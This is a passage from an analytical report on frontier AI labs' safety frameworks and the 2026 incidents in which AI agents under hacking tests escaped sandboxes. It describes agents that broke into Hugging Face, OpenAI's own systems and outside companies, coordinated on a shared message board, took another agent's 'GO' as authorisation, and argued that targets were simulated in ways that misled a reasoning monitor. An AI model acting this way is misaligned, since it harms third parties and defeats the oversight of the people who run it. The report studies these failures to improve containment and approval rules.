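Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. One of its changes lets Anthropic limit the complete Risk Reports to 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees, while other staff with normal clearance see a lightly edited version. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and checked by an editor, cites the Financial Times as reporting in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The stricter rules for highly capable models now apply if that part is the threshold for automated research, which is unconfirmed.

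### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the company's first system, which had four levels of risk. Version 2, from April 2025, has only two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. It reaches Critical if it could open a new kind of route that has no precedent. OpenAI applies the levels in three areas:

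| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks on such targets |
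| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a high bar for an ordinary company but far below civilisational-scale harm, for which the framework has no separate level. The framework's levels follow severity only loosely. A model moves from High to Critical because the threat is new, although OpenAI expects some Critical threats to be much deadlier.

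A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This is an important improvement on rules that apply only at release, because an agent can escape from a laboratory before then.

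In 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model should have. For all three areas, the framework therefore requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified them. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might already have reached that level in cybersecurity.

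The framework also covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, so the stricter rules can apply before any test confirms the ability. If a model might be hiding its abilities, the company may use a cautious upper estimate instead of the test score, which suits the choice of containment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows a similar approach in use. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security rules once it could not rule out the Critical level, though it was preliminary test results that prompted the pause.

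OpenAI's framework also warns that a model skilled enough at hacking to get around sandboxes and monitoring could prevent the company from tracking every other danger. It suggests giving a model an easier version of the real security controls to break. If the model fails, the company has some evidence that the real controls will hold. This is a good way to choose containment before a risky test, but OpenAI lists it as an example and doesn't require it.

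Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to respond to careless competitors. It may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

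*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about version 2, welcomes the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse them.

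The advisory group is weaker than this chain may suggest. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also act without the group, which, in the framework's words, has no ability to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it must learn about the problem in time to do so. If the board meets after an overnight test has started, it may be too late.

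The advisory group can also request deeper tests, including tests by outside experts, but the framework doesn't require a team to get the group's consent before running one. The group may therefore order a dangerous test of whether a model is Critical without having to check the sandbox first.

OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in August 2026. This did not formally change who decides, because the framework assigns decisions to the advisory group and leadership. But the group relies on the reports it receives, so it matters who now prepares them. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

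OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November. In late September it published guidelines for one kind of training and said it was still working on a framework to formalise them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers particular legal obligations and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

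OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is probably the best guide to what the rewrite will contain. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This improves on reviewing only releases, but most tests for dangerous capabilities happen during the research stage, before either review. OpenAI also says only that the advisory group "may" review its judgements at each stage.

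Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, went further in a proposal reported on 1 December. They rightly want companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before their models pass each agreed limit on ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### What the rules mean for a dangerous test

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
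|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter containment? | No threshold does so directly. The four thresholds mainly call for protection against misuse, theft and sabotage | High calls for stronger security, and Critical for safeguards throughout development |
| Does it apply before the dangerous test, or only after its result? | Usually after, though Anthropic has acted on an uncertain result | Usually after, but a forecast of Critical is enough |
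| Who can say no? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board afterwards. The advisory group only recommends |

Suppose a team at either company wants to test a model's hacking ability with its refusals removed, and asks for a live connection so that the agent can install software. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions and could treat this as one, but the policy doesn't say that it is. At OpenAI, the test needs safeguards if the company expects the model to reach Critical. If it expects the model to stay at High, the general security rules apply, which include isolating workloads and dividing up networks. OpenAI's framework doesn't say who must approve the connection in either case.

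Both companies may have unpublished internal procedures for this, but they could fill the gap in their published rules by requiring someone outside the testing team to approve containment before any test that gives a model tools while its safeguards are disabled. This rule wouldn't depend on a capability threshold, so it would also work when nobody knows how capable the model is. It also wouldn't stop a company from training or releasing models, so Anthropic's worry about falling behind competitors would hardly apply.

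### How the policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study, graded the published policies of 12 developers. Its six authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Each of the 780 scores came with quotations, reasons and suggestions.

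Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

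A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The scores are based on what the companies had written, not what they did, and mostly reflect whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one. The paper acknowledges that the scoring involved judgement. Siméon Campos, one of its authors, had also helped to write the ideal against which the companies were measured. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0, so it can't show whether the new policy is better or worse.

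Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a team can decide after the fact that the risk of its test was small enough, which is what Kent wanted physicists to avoid. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed, which is the purpose of open-ended exploration. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

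Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These weaknesses are the easiest to fix because any company can decide today who has the right to refuse a test, while nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a new model will escape.

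## OpenAI's July 2026 test incident and the rules that followed

OpenAI's published rules did not say who had to approve a dangerous test. In July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. They had looked into the test itself on 27 June and let it continue, then restarted it after repairs four days before the break-in.

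The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Two models took part in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, although OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than customers get. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release.

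### A routine test

OpenAI's technical report describes the work as "routine testing" of the prototype's hacking ability and does not name anyone who approved it. The team that ran the test could presumably have changed or cancelled it.

A reviewer could have found several reasons to worry about the plan. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. Each choice made sense for measuring the most a model could do, but together they put very persistent agents in front of problems they couldn't solve. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

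OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure. The company had also built monitors that check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had to remove the refusals and filters that block hacking, but it did not have to remove the protections that keep an agent within its task. In later experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test when OpenAI added the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. Those instructions might lower a model's score, but a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning would probably affect the score much less.

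### The warnings in May

The first signs came during training. On 8 May an agent tried to get internet access because its task depended on files it could not open. Four days later another agent left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and began to reply. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. The people running the training could presumably have paused it in May. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it started adding a procedure for misbehaving agents only after July, with rules on which behaviour staff must report and to whom.

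Missing these signs delayed the response and may also have let the prototype learn the habits that caused the trouble before the hacking test began. The prototype was still in training, which sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the prototype, it found that agents probed their surroundings and shared forbidden data with each other more often as the run went on.

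### The decision on 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the shared service. The next day a security tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. The on-call responders traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

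Hacking tests are meant to produce hacking, so an alert alone would not have justified stopping one. But the agents were supposed to attack the practice software and to work separately, and the responders had found them doing neither. That should have been enough to pause the run while someone checked how far the agents had got. Responders did not find the administrator-level break-in until 5 July.

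The responders were in the best position to stop the run, but the report describes them as giving advice and doesn't make clear who could have overruled them. They also seem to have had no rule about which behaviours required a stop. OpenAI has since promised to define those behaviours.

### Restarting after two days

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders investigated the next day, found the break-in and took the service offline. Over two days they rebuilt it, removed the login details that agents had been sharing and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

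Agents regained internet access by another route just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI's chronology also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, before the tests resumed, which could have served as another warning.

Whoever approved the restart (OpenAI does not say who) had good evidence that the known flaw was gone, but little reason to think that the agents would stop looking for other flaws. The team that had seen the warning signs in May could have told them that the agents had been doing this for weeks, in more than one training run. Lu's advice to check any saved material before a restart also applies to the model itself, which was the most important saved material. OpenAI had cleared the messages out of the service, then restarted the test with a model that had learned to use them.

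### The break-in and its discovery

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for several of its systems. They were looking for answers to the test. Many already had the hidden string but had read a public description of ExploitGym and believed they also had to prove they had found it properly. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

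Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, but it treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as authorisation and went ahead. Requiring approval is therefore useful only if agents can't approve each other's actions.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in at the time. Hugging Face found it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

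OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing only because they had also attacked OpenAI. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, and by the evening they had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July it compared stolen login details with Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

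OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that few people had been using.

OpenAI has said several times that Astra, its next major model, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which appears to be right. However, some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, with different later training. These agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

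### Why the release checks missed the prototype

The prototype met none of the triggers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not plan to release it, only a few people used it, and nobody had classified it as Critical. The framework's general security measures for High models may have applied, and OpenAI did use a sandbox, but the framework required no further check before the test.

OpenAI's other safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026, has a similar gap. It covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they will get around human oversight.

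OpenAI already had evidence that waiting until release was risky. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, the day investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face, describes how a few staff tried a model built for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that the usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again. This was a sensible response to an internal problem, but OpenAI had not taken the same care with its hacking tests.

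People also disagree about whether the July models were already Critical. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the break-in showed that they were. OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to part of the framework's definition of Critical. OpenAI still kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High and later called Astra its first Critical model.

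OpenAI could argue that its levels apply to a single model, whereas in July many agents pooled their discoveries for days. If so, testing agents one at a time underestimates the danger, and containment should be strong enough for the whole group.

### The pauses in August

OpenAI tested Astra in early August and decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the result the next day. It also announced stricter security requirements and a pause in any Astra work that did not meet them. OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

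Unlike in July, OpenAI did not need to know exactly how dangerous the model was before it acted. But the stricter rules again came only after the tests that prompted them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes wider pauses. Several involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

| What OpenAI paused | When | What it required before resuming |
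|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use the internet | Immediately after the incident | A safer way to run code, then a check of each job |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | A move to a more secure environment |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the incident | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
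| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller trials and new safety and security requirements |

OpenAI says these measures were very expensive and delayed its research. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first, which partly answers the objection that strict containment delays the work that makes models safer.

The company also made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers any use with tools. Simple detectors check all the text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the proportion varies a lot between jobs.

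OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. If that day's alert had counted as one of the most serious, they would have had to pause the run, because they already knew the alarm was real. On 19 July the same rule would have stopped the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets.

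An agent can still do a lot in an hour. On 11 July the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers three minutes after uploading the file they used in the attack. The new rule would have helped in July mainly because the agents had already been on the internet for three days by then. OpenAI says it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, which would work better against faster attacks.

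OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on records of the July activity and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, the replay is better evidence that they would catch the same behaviour again than that they would catch something new. Alerts also help only if people act on them, which did not happen on 27 June.

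### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of attacking known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did well again, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Although the test had a fixed set of tasks, an approver who had read the list of flaws would not have expected this.

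In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It formally called Astra Critical only once it believed it had suitable safeguards, 25 days after saying it could not rule out that level. Without such safeguards, the label would have halted development. The delay probably did little harm, since OpenAI had treated Astra with extra caution in the meantime. But the company chose the safeguards, judged them and decided when the label applied.

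It had also decided on 28 August to restart its largest training run, for future versions of Astra. The announcement says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but does not say who approved the restart. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. It placed agents in a simulated version of ExploitGym, gave them the hardest tasks and left tempting targets in the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Simulation is a good way to learn from an accident without risking another. But the result is weak evidence of how other models would behave, including new versions of Astra that OpenAI was still training.

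### Another escape and the turn to safety cases

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI was more willing to stop work than it had been in July. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, whereas in July it had restarted its hacking tests after only two days, even though that break-in was more serious.

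The escape also shows that the new containment was weaker than OpenAI had hoped. In August the company said it had designed its network controls so that no single compromised job or service could open a route to the internet. A month later, a configuration error gave a model internet access. Either the new controls did not yet protect this training run or they did not work as intended. OpenAI has since said that it trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and behind several layers of isolation.

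According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI then turned to safety cases. It published guidelines for reinforcement learning in late September, and by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company also asks for stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It accepts that this will slow its releases.

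A safety case might have helped before the July test, because the team would have had to explain why agents that took control of the shared service still could not reach the internet. The service had an internet connection, so nobody could have given a good answer. But an approver would have had to ask for that explanation, and Raj does not say who approves OpenAI's safety cases or how often they reject one. Approvers who work closely with the team may accept its assumptions about the sandbox.

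### The 35-second stop

In July OpenAI had trouble stopping everything it wanted to stop. On 9 November it announced a central system for stopping research jobs, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Each job gets its own identification number, and the computers that run the models keep checking whether that job may continue. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the jobs it controls.

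This is much better than relying on each research team to write its own off switch, because an approver can withdraw consent for a job without knowing how the team built it. OpenAI could also refuse to issue a number to any job that lacks an approved safety case, which would make it hard to start an unapproved test.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop. The research program around the model may keep running after that, although it can get nothing more from the model. Anything the agent has already started on another company's servers could presumably keep running too. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and has not said how often staff have used it or how many of those stops were false alarms.

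### Three stages, with reviews between them

On 18 November OpenAI published a scheme that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model may reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Several layers of isolation |
| Internal deployment | Potentially the wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Training in good behaviour, system-level safeguards and close monitoring |
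| Release | Customers and the tools they connect | Protection against both misuse and misbehaviour |

The review before internal deployment is valuable because containment becomes much looser at that point. A model that could reach almost nothing during research may be able to read OpenAI's code and messages the next day. Someone should check that it behaves well before it gets that access, even if the company never plans to sell it.

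The July prototype, however, might never have faced either review. A few researchers used it for experiments, so it could have stayed in the research stage permanently. The new scheme would have given it a stronger sandbox, monitoring and a safety case, which are improvements. But the decision to run a dangerous test would still have depended on whoever approved the safety case.

Research rules may soon matter even more. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article based on Axios reporting, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic find some unreleased models more capable and harder to control. People at the companies have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratory, in which case the models would never reach a release review. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk, and the July incident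 supports that.

OpenAI has kept releasing new models quickly despite the reviews. The company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day before it published the scheme.

### Whether containment now follows severity

OpenAI now contains more capable models more strictly. Models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol need monitoring when they train or take tests with tools. Astra needs it whenever it uses tools, and also gets the strictest security. All hacking-related work gets that security too, whichever model OpenAI uses. This rule would have covered the July test without anyone having to classify the prototype first, so it fixes the most obvious part of the problem.

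But the new rules mostly address hacking ability, which is only part of severity. In the cost comparison, a model's hacking ability mainly raises p, the chance that containment fails. It can also raise S, the size of the harm, but so can other abilities. A model that could help design a pandemic virus might be mediocre at hacking. Under the August rules, a biology test that gave such a model tools would need monitoring if the model was at least as capable as Sol, but the strictest security would apply only if the model was Astra or the work counted as cyber-related. OpenAI also did not add a stricter level of containment for models that might cause civilisational-scale harm.

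Dealing with hacking first made sense because hacking caused the incident, and a model that can break out of a sandbox makes every other test more dangerous. OpenAI could now extend its strictest security to any test, including in biology, that gives a model tools and in which success would suggest a Critical ability. Such tests are probably a small share of its work, so the added burden should be modest compared with pausing its largest training run.

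### Whether approval has moved outside the company

OpenAI gave outsiders a larger role after July, but it does not need their consent before running a dangerous test. It brought in METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review. In August the company said government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's abilities. These steps give OpenAI better information, but the company still decides what to do with it.

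The outsiders closest to the tests are the assessors described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. They come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and work inside OpenAI with some of the same material as its researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this material can include unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems.

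Their tasks are useful but narrow. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

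Sam Altman had promised in September that assessors would get the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and all four choices, but says the access is nowhere near that level. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and someone would need to know that before trusting its internal approvals. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and could not understand why they had to.

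HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. That would be a serious limitation in a case like July's, because the most important fact in May was that one team knew something the incident leaders did not, and an assessor would most likely discover that by reading messages or talking to staff. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

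Apollo and Transluce also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July prototype was used only internally, so the public might not hear about any problems Transluce finds in a similar model.

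METR had also wanted to study OpenAI's internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example, but the agreement covers only the one training run. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An independent count would help establish whether the July break-in was exceptional.

OpenAI's most ambitious idea is for several companies to accept the same limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises Altman and Brockman's proposal, whose first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, and says this happened to it. Shared limits would reduce that competitive pressure, but a company could still approve its own dangerous tests below the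 limit, and the July prototype might well have been below it.

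## When outside evaluators run the test

OpenAI ran its July hacking test on its own systems. Developers also have outside evaluators test their models, because outsiders have less at stake in the launch. In 2026, some of those outside tests reached real organisations too. Models from four developers broke into companies during tests at Irregular, a firm that builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agents under test tried to deceive people on the public internet.

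In an outside test, the developer and the evaluator split decisions that a single team would otherwise make. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets the evaluator use it over a network, while the evaluator provides the machines on which the model acts. Either side can do the rest of the work.

| Decision | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's test in July |
|---|---|---|
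| Who set the network access? | Irregular's environment was open by mistake, while Anthropic's instructions told the model it was closed | AISI opened it on purpose |
| Who switched the safeguards off? | Anthropic supplied models without its usual filters | AISI did, with the developers' permission |
| Who watched? | Apparently nobody in real time | AISI's general security team, but nobody assigned to the test |
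| Who told the people affected? | Anthropic | AISI |

### Irregular's open connection

In the tests at Irregular, a model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

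Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest breach dated from April. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

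In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth breach, from January. The AI agent it used to find relevant records in its July search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering records for METR to review, about seven months after the breach. It then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

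| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Copied a company's data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Eventually stopped |
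| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The Opus 4.7 breach resulted from two mistakes. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's mid-August review, says the firm's engineers invented a name for the target company and did not notice that a real website had the same name. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website instead.

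Irregular says that such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even a very rare failure will eventually happen. It also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, which leaves little time to check each environment or read the records.

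Anthropic could also have noticed the problem, since it had the records of the runs. In April it had started a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. The company generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter on 2 September who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. He said Anthropic had not answered an earlier version of the question.

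### Whether the models or the set-up were to blame

In July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had said in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. By September Anthropic thought it had trusted those statements too much. When it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

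The newer models are safer, but not safe enough to test on an open connection. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation.

Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Evaluators should therefore watch network traffic as well as the model's reasoning, because the traffic shows where messages went even if the model is wrong about whether a server is real.

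None of this makes the open connection less important. Anthropic believes the breaches would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### One supplier, four developers

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and said the model had also found and used login details for the site.

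Meta confirmed a similar breach within days. It attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta would not give NPR (2026) more details about what the model did. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays a report that Google later confirmed three more break-ins, which its Gemini model had carried out in May, also during a test by Irregular. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published what it changed afterwards.

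Irregular's review describes the public disclosures as the same underlying issue rather than materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He is right, since each victim had its own systems to repair. The review gave no total number of incidents. Irregular said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation and Anthropic's fourth breach both came later.

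Irregular says it disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual reviews and created a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree on each test's set-up with its customers in writing and to check invented names again before each run. The written agreement should help most, because Anthropic wrote instructions for a closed environment and Irregular provided an open one. Comparing the two would have exposed the mistake.

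Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them after setting conditions for evaluators:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the main test, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it doesn't.
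- The instructions say what the model may and may not touch. They tell it not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

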